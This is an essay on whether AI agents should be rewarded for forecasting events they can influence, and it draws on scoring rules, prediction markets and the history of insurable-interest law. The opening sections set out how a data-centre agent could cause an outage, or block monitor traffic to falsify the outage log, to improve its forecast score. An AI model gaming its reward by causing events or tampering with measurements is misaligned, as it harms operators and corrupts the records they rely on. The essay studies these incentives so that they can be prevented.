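# Should AI Agents Be Rewarded for Forecasting Outcomes They Can Influence?

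## How a reward for accuracy can become a reward for causing the event

In AI forecasting, an AI system estimates the probability of a future event, such as a central bank cutting interest rates by June. Once the outcome is known, a formula turns the probability and the outcome into a reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) and *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) both train models this way on live events, and *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests agents that trade on prediction markets, where a good forecast earns money. These rewards work as intended only if the forecaster doesn't influence the event. An AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions, may be able to bring about the event it forecast, and a reward for accuracy can then become a reward for causing that event.

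Some AI agents already help run data centres. NVIDIA (2026) uses a team of agents on its own production clusters to detect failures, trace their causes through hardware, network and scheduling, and recommend fixes to engineers. The abstract of *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), a QCon AI conference talk by a Microsoft engineer, describes agents that handle routine failures themselves. Suppose an operator also asked such an agent every Monday for the probability that a certain cluster would have an outage before Sunday, and rewarded it for accuracy. Engineers could use the forecast to move long jobs off a cluster that is likely to fail, and the agent is well placed to make it because it has a better view of the temperatures and error logs than anyone on the staff. But the agent can also cause an outage with a single badly timed restart.

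People who know more about an outcome often also have influence over it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer, who may know better than the public how a vote will go and may also be able to change it.

### Scores that pay for honesty

A single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, she may still have judged the chances correctly. Meteorologists argued for half a century over how to grade such forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes how forecasters tended to hedge or play the scoring system instead of stating what they expected. Brier wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He squared the gap between the stated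 probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and averaged the results over many forecasts. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The forecaster scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

Turned the other way up, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst, the Brier score for one yes-or-no event is

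score = 1 − (y − r)²

where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the forecaster's score works out on average at

expected score = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals q. Any other report lowers the expected score. This makes the formula a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the highest expected score by reporting its true probability. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) derives the term q(1 − q) as an honest forecaster's expected loss, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. Someone who honestly forecasts a fair coin toss expects a score of 0.75 and cannot raise it.

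In a 1956 paper on paying for forecasts, the computer scientist John McCarthy included the numbered assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is the person or organisation that asks for the forecast and pays or trains the forecaster. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event. The assumption was harmless in the original application because the forecaster was a weatherman, as McCarthy recalled in a 1981 letter, and a weatherman cannot influence the weather.

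### What the agent earns by causing the outage

Suppose the data-centre agent has reported a probability of 0.8. It scores 1 − (1 − 0.8)² = 0.96 if the outage happens during the week and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The difference of 0.60 is the agent's stake in the outage, meaning the amount it gains or loses depending on whether the outage happens. If the cluster is still running normally on Saturday night, the agent is almost certain to score 0.36, so a restart that brings the cluster down would raise its expected score by nearly 0.60.

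For a report of r, the stake is 2r − 1, which is positive when r is above one half and negative when it is below. Using the agent only for unlikely outages does not remove the incentive to cause them, because the agent chooses its report and its actions together. After a report of 0.2, the stake is −0.60 and the agent gains by keeping the cluster up, but it could have reported 1 and planned to take the cluster down. If the true probability of an outage is 0.2, an honest agent that leaves the cluster alone expects a reward of 0.84. An agent that reports 1 and then causes the outage gets 1 every time and has a perfect forecasting record.

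| What the agent does | Chance of an outage | Report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cluster alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Carries out extra maintenance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Rules out an outage entirely | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causes an outage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent gets the same reward from a guaranteed outage as from guaranteed uptime, because the formula doesn't include which one the operator wanted. An outage is easier to guarantee, because causing one takes a single command, while preventing every outage means defending against power faults, failed cables and other people's software. An agent with no other reward therefore does best by causing an outage.

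If an agent had only partial control and could raise the risk from 0.2 to no more than 0.5, doing so would lower its expected score to 0.75, because the week would be harder to predict. Raising the risk improves the agent's score only if it can push the risk past 0.8. An agent with less power than that scores better by reducing the risk, which is what the operator wanted. The Brier score by itself is therefore most dangerous when an agent has nearly complete control over the event, and an agent running a data centre comes close to having that much control.

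An agent can learn to cause the events it forecasts without scheming. Sempere and Lawsen list several ways a bad incentive can affect forecasting by humans: some people exploit it knowingly, some happen to act on it and rise in the rankings, and some learn it from the scores they get as feedback. Training an AI system resembles the last of these, since it strengthens whatever behaviour preceded high reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) raises the same concern, that a capable system trained to minimise prediction error might learn to influence the world it is meant to model.

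How far a given agent would go to make its own forecasts come true is an empirical question that existing tests of forecasting skill are poorly suited to answer. In *FutureWorld*, the agent searches, reads, reasons and predicts, so it has few ways to influence events. *PredictionMarketBench* replays past market data, so the agent cannot change the outcomes. A model could do well on both without its developers learning how it behaves when it can influence the outcomes it forecasts.

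### Event contracts

Prediction markets create the same incentive with money. Traders buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. Traders buy "yes" contracts when they think the event is more likely than the price implies, so a price of 20 cents serves as a rough probability of 20%. At settlement, a named source determines whether the event occurred and who gets paid.

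An agent that buys 1,000 "yes" contracts on the outage at 20 cents each spends $200. If the price is fair and the agent does nothing, it gets $200 back on average. If it causes the outage, it collects $1,000, a profit of $800. Under the Brier score, an agent has at most one point at stake on each question, but a trader can raise its stake by buying more contracts for as long as someone will sell them. Holders of "no" contracts gain if they prevent the event, which helps the principal when the event is an outage but hurts when it is something the principal wants. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives an example of each danger: a market on a terrorist attack may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will ship may encourage sabotage.

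The best-known public dispute over this problem took place in 2003, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a Policy Analysis Market on geopolitical events and included the assassination of Yasser Arafat among its examples. Public outcry ended the project. *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, course notes by Shah and Steinhardt, describes how an unscrupulous trader could have bet on the assassination and then arranged it. It argues that nobody sensible would have done so, because so little money changed hands on such markets that the assassin stood to make only about $300. That is a fair argument about human assassins, but it is less reassuring about an AI agent that already controls a data centre. Causing an outage may take such an agent almost no effort, so a small reward could be enough to motivate it.

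Traders who control the event also make the price less reliable as a forecast. Chakraborty and Das model two such traders, Alice and Bob, who trade in turn and then vote. The contract pays out according to the average of their votes. The price starts at one half, and if Alice raises it, her best vote is "yes" whatever Bob does. In a market that uses a quadratic scoring rule like Brier's, if she stops below 0.75, Bob does best to push the price to 1 and also vote "yes". If she goes above 0.75, he earns more by moving the price back to one half and voting "no", which makes one half the correct price. In both cases, his vote does not depend on his private information. When Bob is likely enough to take part, Alice does best to set the price at exactly 0.75 or 0.25 and share the profit with him. An onlooker who read that price as a probability would learn only which way Alice expected Bob's private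 information to lean.

Insurers call the wider problem moral hazard: people change their behaviour when a contract pays them for, or protects them from, an event they can affect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which deals with insuring losses from autonomous AI, lists two forms of it: providers with full cover invest less in safety, and customers with cover may deploy agents where more is at stake. The hazard is small when the insured party has no control over the event. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds little moral hazard in insuring businesses against the failure of an AI model they rent from someone else, since they do not control the provider. The agent that runs the data centre, however, does have control over the event it forecasts.

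### Three routes from forecast to outcome

The simplest way for an agent to make its forecast come true is to act on the event, as with the restart. Operators can limit this with closed action sets, one of the guardrails in the QCon AI abstract, which confine an agent to a fixed list of operations. But any list long enough to be useful will probably still include an operation, such as a restart, that can take a cluster down if run at the wrong moment.

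An agent can also interfere with the measurement used to score its forecast. Suppose the operator counts as an outage any five minutes in which a monitoring program gets no reply from the cluster. By blocking the monitor's traffic, an agent could make the log show an outage that no user noticed. After forecasting a low chance of an outage, it could keep a real one out of the log, which is worse because engineers rely on that log to find faults. A designer who checks only whether the agent can affect the cluster's machines would miss both kinds of interference.

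The remaining way an agent can influence an outcome is by publishing its forecast, since people who read it may act on it. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an Ebola epidemic, where different forecasts may provoke different responses and so different numbers of deaths. The forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative predictions, and *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward an expert for using them to manipulate the world. An agent can have this influence even without direct control of any equipment. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes Prism, a read-only system that monitors data from power and cooling equipment for early signs of trouble and advises the staff. Prism cannot restart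 a machine or edit a log, but the staff may well act on its advice.

### The rule from insurance

English statutes of the eighteenth century laid down the insurable-interest rule, under which a person may insure against an event only if the event would harm them. If the payout is no larger than the harm, the policyholder gains nothing by causing the event.

McCarthy's letter contains a related idea from the forecaster's side. He conjectured that when the outcome of a business depends entirely on one contractor, the only way to make the contractor try as hard as the owner would is to sell him the business. An AI agent's designer cannot sell it a data centre, but can choose what it gains and loses when the data centre fails.

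Before making that choice, the designer has to ask whether the agent can influence the outcome by any of these routes. If it cannot, an ordinary proper scoring rule is enough. If it can, the designer must ask whether the agent needs a stake in the outcome at all, and only if it does, decide which outcome the stake should favor and how large it should be. Forecasts that change the outcome by being published need separate treatment. Somebody also has to enforce the resulting rule on agents whose other interests may be hard to see. Insurers have more than two centuries of experience with how such a rule affects people.

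## The insurable-interest rule and the wagers it was written to stop

In the early eighteenth century, an English merchant could insure a ship he didn't own, and a London tradesman could insure the life of a prime minister he had never met. If the ship sank or the minister died, the buyer collected the full sum without having suffered a loss himself. Contracts like these became known as wager policies. Parliament responded by requiring the policyholder to have an insurable interest, meaning that the insured event would harm him.

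### What people were buying

Underwriters, who take on a risk in return for a premium, made wagers on ships possible by selling policies "interest or no interest", or by agreeing to treat the policy itself as proof that the buyer had an interest. English courts were reluctant to override such terms, according to *Insurance Contract Law* (2015), a paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The wording also helped honest merchants with real cargo at sea, who might struggle to prove the exact size of a loss. According to i-law's *Marine Insurance*, a practitioners' treatise, problems of proof were one reason traders kept using these clauses long after Parliament had banned them.

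Wager policies also paid out differently, according to an old account quoted by the insurance-law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law. The holder of an ordinary policy recovered whatever he had lost, in whole or in part, but the holder of a wager policy could recover only for a total loss. A gambler therefore needed the ship to sink, because he collected nothing if it reached port damaged.

Policies on lives had openly quoted prices. In 1768 the *London Chronicle* printed a list of the bets on offer at Lloyd's Coffee-house, where underwriters met. Francis reprints the list in *Annals, Anecdotes and Legends* (1853). A year's cover on the life of the politician John Wilkes cost 5 per cent, on condition that he stayed in prison. Cover on an alderman's life cost 7 per cent, and a bet on a declaration of war with France or Spain within the year cost 8 guineas per cent. The Wilkes policy cost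 £5 for every £100 it would pay if he died, much like an event contract that costs five cents and pays a dollar.

Francis's other stories need more caution, because he was writing a popular history nearly eighty years after Parliament banned these bets and seldom named a source. He writes that a speculator abandoned some 800 German migrants without food in a London field in 1765, and that underwriters took bets on how many would die within the week. He also quotes an older book's claim that sick people saw the odds on their own lives in the newspaper, despaired and died sooner. If that happened, it was an early case of a published forecast helping to cause the outcome it predicted. But the Law Commission reports it only as something that many people believed, and neither he nor the Commission names a victim. Francis also hints that wagers might explain some unsolved murders, but he gives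 no example.

The historian Geoffrey Clark offers firmer evidence, because he worked from the surviving records of the early life insurance societies. Rosenhaft's review of his 1999 book *Betting on Lives*, in Reviews in History, reports that the number of policyholders peaked at around 10,000 shortly before the South Sea Bubble burst in 1720, and that there were signs of speculation even among people who bought on a small scale. Clark also found circles of relatives, servants and neighbours who bought and sold policies on one another's lives. He suspects that they were using the policies as security for loans. If he is right, some of the people who seem to have been betting on a neighbour's death would have lost money if the neighbour died, and we cannot tell from the policy alone which people they were. Clark's *Life insurance in the society and culture of London, 1700–75* (1997) explains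 that until 1774 no law limited who could insure whom, so prudent savers and gamblers belonged to the same societies and their interests clashed.

Underwriters themselves complained about the practice. In March 1774 a group that had broken away from the old coffee-house to form New Lloyd's condemned "Speculative Insurances on the Lives of Persons" at its first meeting. It urged insurers to refuse such policies and to show "a proper Resentment" towards brokers who offered them. Although looking more respectable than its rival would have helped its business, the group had no reason to invent a scandal about its own trade.

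In one documented case, people stood to profit from a death that others had the power to order or prevent. Admiral Byng failed to relieve Minorca from a French siege in 1756, and a court martial sentenced him to death but recommended mercy. George II ignored the recommendation, and a firing squad shot Byng in 1757. People who had insured his life then claimed on their policies, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurable Interest* (2008). There is no suggestion that any of them had swayed the King. But Francis thought a financial interest in someone's death was "fearful odds against benevolent feeling", and he pointed out that the people who traded in such policies included merchants of good family, whose opinions carried weight.

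### The Acts of 1745 and 1774, clause by clause

Parliament dealt with ships first, in the Marine Insurance Act 1745, which took effect in August 1746. In the preamble, Parliament complained, without giving figures, that "great numbers of ships, with their cargoes, have been fraudulently lost or destroyed", and that wager policies helped smugglers by protecting them from loss.

The main clause voided four kinds of policy on British ships and their cargoes:

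- policies made "interest or no interest";
- policies that accepted no proof of interest beyond the policy itself;
- policies made by way of gaming or wagering;
- policies made without benefit of salvage to the insurer.

Salvage here means whatever someone recovers from the wreck. An owner who is paid in full for a lost ship hands the remains over to the insurer. A gambler who never owned the ship has nothing to hand over, so a policy that waived salvage was probably a bet.

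Voiding a contract only stops a court from enforcing it, so people who trusted each other could still honor it. Businessmen kept pinning slips to their policies that declared the policy to be proof of interest, and used pins so that they could tear the slips off later. Lord Justice Scrutton, whom i-law cites, complained in the twentieth century that the only evidence of such a slip was usually two pinholes in the margin or a torn edge. In 1909 Parliament made it a crime to take out marine insurance without an interest, but a century later nobody had brought a prosecution.

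The 1745 Act did not cover bets on lives, which continued for almost thirty years. Parliament then passed the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, which has only four sections.

Section 1 forbids insurance on a life, or on "any other event or events whatsoever", if the person who stands to benefit has no interest in it, and makes any such policy void. The test applies to the person "for whose use, benefit, or on whose account" the policy exists, so a gambler could not satisfy it by having a friend with an interest take out the policy.

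In 1777 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, applied the Act's words about other events to a policy on the sex of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat whose sex was a matter of public speculation. According to Francis, the broker took 35 guineas and promised to return 100 if d'Eon proved to be a woman. Mansfield ruled that a policy without an insurable interest broke the new Act even if it had nothing to do with anyone's death.

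Section 2 requires the policy to name the person who has the interest or will receive the benefit. Section 3 lets that person recover no more than the value of the interest. Section 4 exempts honest insurance on ships, goods and merchandise.

### Direction, identity and size

These provisions determine whether the event helps or hurts the holder, who the holder is, and how much the holder can collect. Anyone designing a stake for a forecaster has to decide the same three things.

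Parliament was vaguest about whether the policyholder had to stand to lose from the insured event. The full title of the 1774 Act allows insurance by people with "an Interest in the Life or Death" of the person insured. Read literally, that would include an heir who would gain from the death. Neither Act defined an interest, so judges had to establish that the event must hurt the holder. In *Lucena v Craufurd* (1806), a case about ships lost on their way to British ports, Mr Justice Lawrence described a person with an interest in a thing as someone who would have "benefit from its existence, prejudice from its destruction". Lord Eldon, in the same case, wanted a narrower test that required a right in the property or under a contract about it.

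The choice between those tests can decide a claim. In *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925), a man owned all the shares in a company, was its main creditor, and insured its timber in his own name. He lost money when the timber burned, but the House of Lords rejected his claim because the timber belonged to the company. Since *Lucena*, English courts have gradually moved towards Lawrence's test, under which an insurable interest depends on what the holder would actually lose. That test is also more useful for an AI agent, because the agent owns nothing and can have an interest in an outcome only through its rewards.

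English judges stayed strict about life insurance. People may insure their own lives or a spouse's for any amount, because the law presumes that affection protects the person insured. Almost everyone else must show that the death would cause them a financial loss the law recognises. In 1830 a father claimed on a policy on his son's life, arguing that he had lost someone who might have looked after him in old age. The judge answered that the parish would have to support him anyway, so it made no difference to him whether the support came from his son or the parish.

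Identity matters because nobody can check direction or size without knowing whose gains and losses to count. Parliament extended the naming requirement to policies on ships and goods in 1788. The requirement has also caught people who were doing nothing wrong. In 2008 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed repealing it for life insurance because a missing name could make a policy taken out honestly illegal.

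A court applied the limit on size in *Hebden v West* (1863). A clerk had insured his employer's life for £5,000 with one company and £2,500 with another. He was guaranteed seven years' employment at £600 a year, worth £4,200 in total. He also owed his employer £4,700, which the employer had promised not to demand during his own lifetime. When the employer died, the first company paid the full £5,000 and the second refused to pay. The court sided with the second company. It counted the salary but not the promise about the loan, which was not legally binding, and held that the clerk had already recovered everything he was entitled to.

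By the court's count, the two policies together would have left the clerk £3,300 better off after his employer's death. If the loan counted in full, he would have been £1,400 worse off. Whether he had a motive to wish his employer dead therefore depended on which of his interests were counted. The court did at least add the policies together. Each company, looking only at its own contract, could have missed that the clerk's total cover was far above his salary. An agent that earns a forecasting score and also trades on the event should likewise be checked for its net exposure, meaning its total gain or loss if the event occurs.

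### What a capped payout achieves

Suppose a ship is worth £1,000 to its owner. Leaving aside the premium, which the holder pays whether or not the ship sinks, the net gain from a sinking is the payout minus the holder's own loss:

net gain = P − L

where P is the payout and L is the loss.

| Holder of the policy | Own loss, L | Payout, P | Net gain if the ship sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a wager policy | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
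| Owner with too much cover | £1,000 | £1,200 | £200 |
| Owner with full cover | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Owner with partial cover | £1,000 | £800 | −£200 |
| Owner with no insurance | £1,000 | £0 | −£1,000 |

The rule requires P to be no greater than L, so it excludes the first two rows and allows the rest. An owner with full cover gains nothing by sinking the ship, but he also has no financial reason to keep it afloat. Before he bought the policy, he would have paid up to £1,000 to prevent an otherwise certain loss, and now he would pay nothing. He gains from the ship's safety only if the insurer leaves part of the loss with him, which neither Act required.

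After reporting 0.8, the data-centre agent has a stake of 0.60 in the outage. If no other part of its reward depends on the outage, it is in the same position as the stranger in the top row. Adding a penalty of 0.60 for an outage would satisfy the insurance rule and make the agent indifferent to whether one happens. The agent would then have no reason to cause an outage, but it would also let one happen if preventing it took any effort.

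The calculation also assumes that someone has measured L correctly and that L stays the same until the event. Life insurance law has careful rules for measuring L but few that deal with later changes in it.

### How a valid policy can turn into a wager

Marine insurance requires an insurable interest at the time of the loss, but English courts have required one for life insurance only when the policy begins. The Law Commission traces this rule to an 1854 case, *Dalby v India and London Life*. A creditor who is owed £1,000 can insure the debtor's life for that amount. If the debtor then repays £900 and the creditor keeps the policy, the debtor's death would cost the creditor £100 and bring in £1,000. A policy on a spouse also remains valid after a divorce. American courts disagree about the timing, but many also require an interest only when the policy begins.

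Selling a policy, which lawyers call assignment, goes further because it can give the right to the money to someone who never had an insurable interest. In *Warnock v. Davis* (1881), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had insured his own life and, by agreement, assigned nine-tenths of the policy to an association that would pay the premiums. The Court required "a reasonable ground" to expect some benefit from the insured person's continued life, through ties of money, blood or affinity. Without one, it held, the contract is a wager that leaves the holder "directly interested in the early death of the assured". The association could keep what it had advanced, with interest, but the rest went to the dead man's estate.

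Thirty years later, in *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), the Court allowed a sale. A man who needed money for an operation had sold his life policy to a doctor, Grigsby, for $100 and a promise to pay the remaining premiums. Justice Holmes warned that insurance without an interest gives the holder "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". He still let Grigsby keep the proceeds, because the seller had taken out the policy honestly and Holmes thought people should be able to sell such policies much as they sell other property. But he would not allow someone with a genuine interest to take out a policy as a front for a stranger's bet. Later disputes over stranger-originated life insurance tested that limit.

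Holmes had a practical reason for this. If only someone with an insurable interest could buy the policy, a sick man who needed cash might have to let it lapse or take whatever the insurer offered. The seller also chooses his buyer, which offers some protection. But an honest sale leaves the buyer with the same sinister incentive as a dishonest one, because the amounts Grigsby stood to gain and lose did not depend on why the policy had been written.

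Assignment also let buyers get around the English rule. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission describe adult children who insure their own lives and assign the policies to parents who depend on them, because the parents cannot insure the children directly. This does no harm, since those parents would suffer from the death. But assignment also supports a market in second-hand endowment policies, through which investors can profit from the deaths of people they have never met. Testing for insurable interest only when the policy is taken out cannot distinguish these cases. A single test at the start would be even weaker for an AI agent, whose rewards and holdings may change many times between when it makes a forecast and when it learns the outcome.

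### Gambling or murder

Historians and judges say the rule was meant both to stop people gambling under the name of insurance and to remove a motive for destroying ships or killing people. *The Insurable Interest Requirement for Life Insurance* (Swisher, 2005) gives both as reasons for the modern American rule. But the two purposes lead to different rules. The bet on d'Eon was gambling, but nobody could win it by changing d'Eon's sex, so a law aimed only at moral hazard would have had little reason to forbid it.

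Loshin (2007), in *Insurance Law's Hapless Busybody*, argues that Parliament was mainly targeting gambling and that concern about incentives to kill took over later, largely in America. The Law Commissions give more weight to fear of murder and destruction as a motive from the beginning. The Acts partly support both views. In 1745 Parliament complained about both gambling and ships lost by fraud, but in the preamble to the 1774 Act it complained only of "a mischievous kind of gaming". On the wording alone, moral hazard was an original reason for the rule on ships, while the evidence on lives points more towards gambling.

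Loshin also explains that the emphasis changed because every insurance contract is a sort of bet, with both sides staking money on an uncertain event, and courts found it hard to say what was wrong with the forbidden bets without pointing to the harm they might cause. In Britain the case against gambling lost most of its legal force when the Gambling Act 2005 made gambling contracts enforceable. Holmes's reason still holds, and only that reason applies to AI forecasters, since they don't need protection from the vice of gambling. An agent that cannot influence an event can safely hold a stake in it, even though the 1774 Act would have voided the same bet between two people.

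### The case for abolishing the rule

Loshin argues that the rule increases the danger it is meant to reduce. Suppose a policy pays $100 on an event with a 20% chance of happening, and there's a 50% chance that a court would find no insurable interest. The policy would cost the insurer $20 on average if courts always enforced it, but the chance that a court will void it lowers the expected cost to $10. The insurer can therefore profit by selling doubtful policies to people who don't know the law and contesting the interest only if they file a claim. Loshin calls this the "insurable interest two-step".

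Loshin's calculation covers only the insurer's side. A 50% chance that the policy is void also halves what a would-be murderer can expect to collect, so the rule still deters a holder who knows about it. If the holder doesn't know about it, the rule deters nothing and gives the insurer a reason to take on more risk. Loshin has good reason to think many buyers don't know, because even the courts disagree about who has an insurable interest. They have split over siblings, stepchildren, unmarried partners, and business partners who contribute nothing. A developer who writes an agent's reward formula can avoid most of this trouble by fixing the payment before the agent acts, so that nobody profits from disputing it later.

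Loshin also makes a stronger objection, that an insurable interest is only a rough guide to whether someone is dangerous. A court may find that a woman has no insurable interest in the life of a favourite aunt whom she would never harm, while the law lets a husband take out as much insurance as he likes on a wife he secretly despises. Property law tolerates similar incentives. If a will leaves a house to one person for life and then to another, the second has a reason to want the first dead. Loshin would leave the problem to insurers, who lose money when policyholders cause losses and so have a reason to screen customers.

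Insurers do have that reason, but only up to the amount they stand to lose. A company that sells £10,000 of cover on a stranger's life loses at most £10,000 if the holder commits murder, and it can raise its premiums to allow for the risk. The person who dies loses far more and has no say in the premium. Loshin himself describes this as a harm that the contract imposes on a third party. That harm is a good reason to have some rule, even a crude one.

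*Patel v Windsor Life* (2008) can be used to argue for or against the insurable-interest requirement. The case concerned applications to several life insurers for cover on one man's life. Insurance Law Monthly's *Insurable interest and fraud* said the case cast serious doubt on whether the requirement protects anyone against fraud by the beneficiary. But the fraud also deceived a number of reputable insurers, which weakens the case for relying on insurers' own vigilance instead.

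Australia has abolished the doctrine and left insurers to decide which policies are too dangerous to sell. The two British Law Commissions considered doing the same in 2008 but held back on life insurance, because they thought a market in insurance on celebrities' lives would be distasteful and possibly dangerous. They proposed instead to widen the rule so that people could insure a partner they lived with, or anyone whose death would probably cost them money. They also suggested allowing people to consent to a stranger's policy on their lives, up to an agreed amount. Requiring consent gives the person at risk a veto, which neither the 1774 Act nor the market provides.

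British insurers have overwhelmingly supported keeping the rule, according to Routledge's summary of a book by Arnold-Dwyer, who argues that the traditional justifications still hold. The insurers' support is weaker evidence for keeping it if Loshin is right that the rule gives them an extra way to avoid paying claims.

The Law Commissions at first proposed dropping the insurable-interest requirement for ordinary property insurance, because a separate test of interest adds little there. Such policies pay only for a loss that the holder proves, so a company cannot claim for a destroyed van if it lost nothing. In the notation above, a stranger's L is zero, so P is zero too. The Commissions later decided to propose keeping the requirement for all insurance.

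A life policy is different because it pays a fixed sum and nobody measures the holder's loss. Forecasting scores and event contracts also pay fixed amounts, regardless of what the person or agent collecting has lost. They lack the safeguard built into property insurance, so a designer has to supply it some other way. The Law Commissions noted that a fixed-sum policy on property, sold to someone with no interest in that property, would look much like a credit derivative, a contract that investors already trade in large amounts.

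## What insurance and credit markets show about moral hazard

The insurable-interest rule assumes that some people who stand to gain from a loss will cause it. A court record can show that one person did so, but researchers have to compare many people with different incentives to learn how often it happens. They have done this with suicides, house fires and car thefts, and more recently with contracts that pay out when a borrower goes bankrupt.

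### Killings for insurance money

In May 1952 Earle Dennison, a nurse in Wetumpka, Alabama, visited her late husband's sister and poisoned the sister's two-year-old daughter, Shirley Weldon. Three companies had insured Shirley's life, for $500, $1,000 and $5,000, with Dennison as the beneficiary. While Shirley lay dying in the hospital where Dennison worked, Dennison drove twelve miles to pay the premium on the smallest policy, which was about to lapse. Alabama executed her for the murder.

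Dennison killed a child whose life she had insured under three policies. All three were void because she was the child's aunt by marriage, which gave her no insurable interest under Alabama law. When the child's father sued the insurers, they argued that worthless policies could not have tempted anyone to kill. The Supreme Court of Alabama answered in *Liberty National Life Insurance Company v. Weldon* (1957) that Dennison had killed because she thought the policies were valid.

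The rule failed to protect Shirley because nobody applied it while she was alive. The agent who sold the $5,000 policy had never met Dennison before that day and said his company had never given him instructions about insurable interest. Dennison got the required medical certificate from a doctor who had never seen the child. All three companies had reserved the right to ask for proof of interest, but they had a financial reason to ask only after Shirley died, when a lack of interest would let them refuse to pay. The court held that the rule exists to protect human life, so insurers must take reasonable care to check for an interest before they issue a policy. It upheld a $75,000 verdict against the three companies, more than eleven times the sum insured.

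The claimants in the *Zong* case did have an insurable interest, because English law at the time treated the captives as cargo. In 1781 the crew of the *Zong*, a Liverpool slave ship, threw about 130 enslaved Africans into the sea. The owners claimed £30 from their insurers for each person, saying that water had run short and the crew had sacrificed some people to save the rest. Marine insurance covered cargo thrown overboard out of necessity, but not captives who died of disease. A jury found for the owners in 1783. Lord Mansfield's court ordered a new trial after hearing that rain had fallen before the last killings. No record of a second trial survives, and nobody prosecuted the crew for murder.

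Disease had already killed many people on the ship. By the owners' accounting, they would receive £30 for a captive who drowned but nothing for one who died of illness. The owners could show an interest in every person they claimed for, and £30 may have been a fair estimate of their expected loss when the voyage began. But once the crew expected someone to die before reaching Jamaica, the owners had almost nothing left to lose financially from that person's death. A limit on recovery like the one in the 1774 Act works only if someone measures the loss at the time when the policyholder can still act, relative to what would otherwise have happened. Parliament later adopted a simpler rule that barred insurers from paying for enslaved people thrown overboard, whatever the reason.

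### Suicide and the end of the exclusion period

Life insurers usually don't pay the sum insured if the policyholder dies by suicide in the first year or two of the policy. When this exclusion period ends, the amount the family would receive jumps overnight, but the policyholder's health and circumstances stay much the same. The insurable-interest rule has no effect here, because the law lets people insure their own lives for any amount.

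*Suicide Facts and Prevention* (2016), an article by the reinsurer RGA, reports that suicides in US claims data spike in the first month after a policy's two-year suicide exclusion ends and stay high afterwards. Suicides accounted for about 5% of the money paid in claims between 2009 and 2013. A 2006 dissertation by Tseng, using data from large American insurers, found that the suicide rate among insured people quadrupled once the exclusion expired.

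Such a jump can have several causes. Some people may buy a policy because they already intend to die. This is adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk are more likely to buy insurance. Others may have bought a policy before they were suicidal and delayed their deaths until it would pay, in which case the exclusion left more time for someone to help them. Moral hazard in the strict sense includes only people who would not have killed themselves without the insurance.

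Some of the jump may also come from the way insurers count. An insurer that refuses a suicide claim in the first two years usually just refunds the premiums. As Munich Re's *Analysis of General and Insured Population Suicides in the U.S.* points out, a suicide rate based on the amounts paid will therefore rise sharply when the exclusion ends, even if the number of deaths stays the same.

Studies that count deaths still find an effect, but a less dramatic one. Yip and Chen (2014), in *A study on the effect of exclusion period on the suicidal risk*, examined 1,243 deaths, including 106 suicides, among customers of one Hong Kong insurer between 1997 and 2011. The risk of suicide was greater after the 12-month exclusion ended. But suicide claims were most concentrated around day 1,039 of the policy, nearly two years later, so people don't appear to have been waiting for the exclusion to end.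 With so few suicides, the timing is uncertain.

In Australia, life insurance commonly excludes suicide for the first 13 months. *Assessing the impact of suicide exclusion periods on life insurance*, by Yip, Pitt and colleagues, found fewer suicides during the exclusion period and more in the two years after it. They also checked whether policyholders were disguising suicides as accidents, and found no significant rise in accidental deaths during the exclusion period. People insured for larger sums had higher suicide rates, but Munich Re's American data show that pattern only from the age of 50.

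*Suicide and Life Insurance* (Chen, Choi and Sawada, 2008) compared OECD countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that, over most of the range, countries with more life insurance per person had more suicide. To test whether insurance increased suicide, the study used differences in the length of the exclusion period, during which policies don't pay out for suicide, to predict how much insurance people bought. This method works only if the exclusion period affects suicide solely through the amount of insurance, which is doubtful because it also determines when a policy would pay out for a suicide. National totals also cannot show whether suicidal people were more likely to buy insurance or whether having insurance made people more likely to kill themselves.

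Whatever the size of the effect, the suicide rate among insured people is low. Munich Re found that, after adjusting for age and sex, the rate in the general US population was 2.3 times as high. Insurers screen applicants' health, and most policyholders never come close to acting on the incentive.

### Fires and over-insurance

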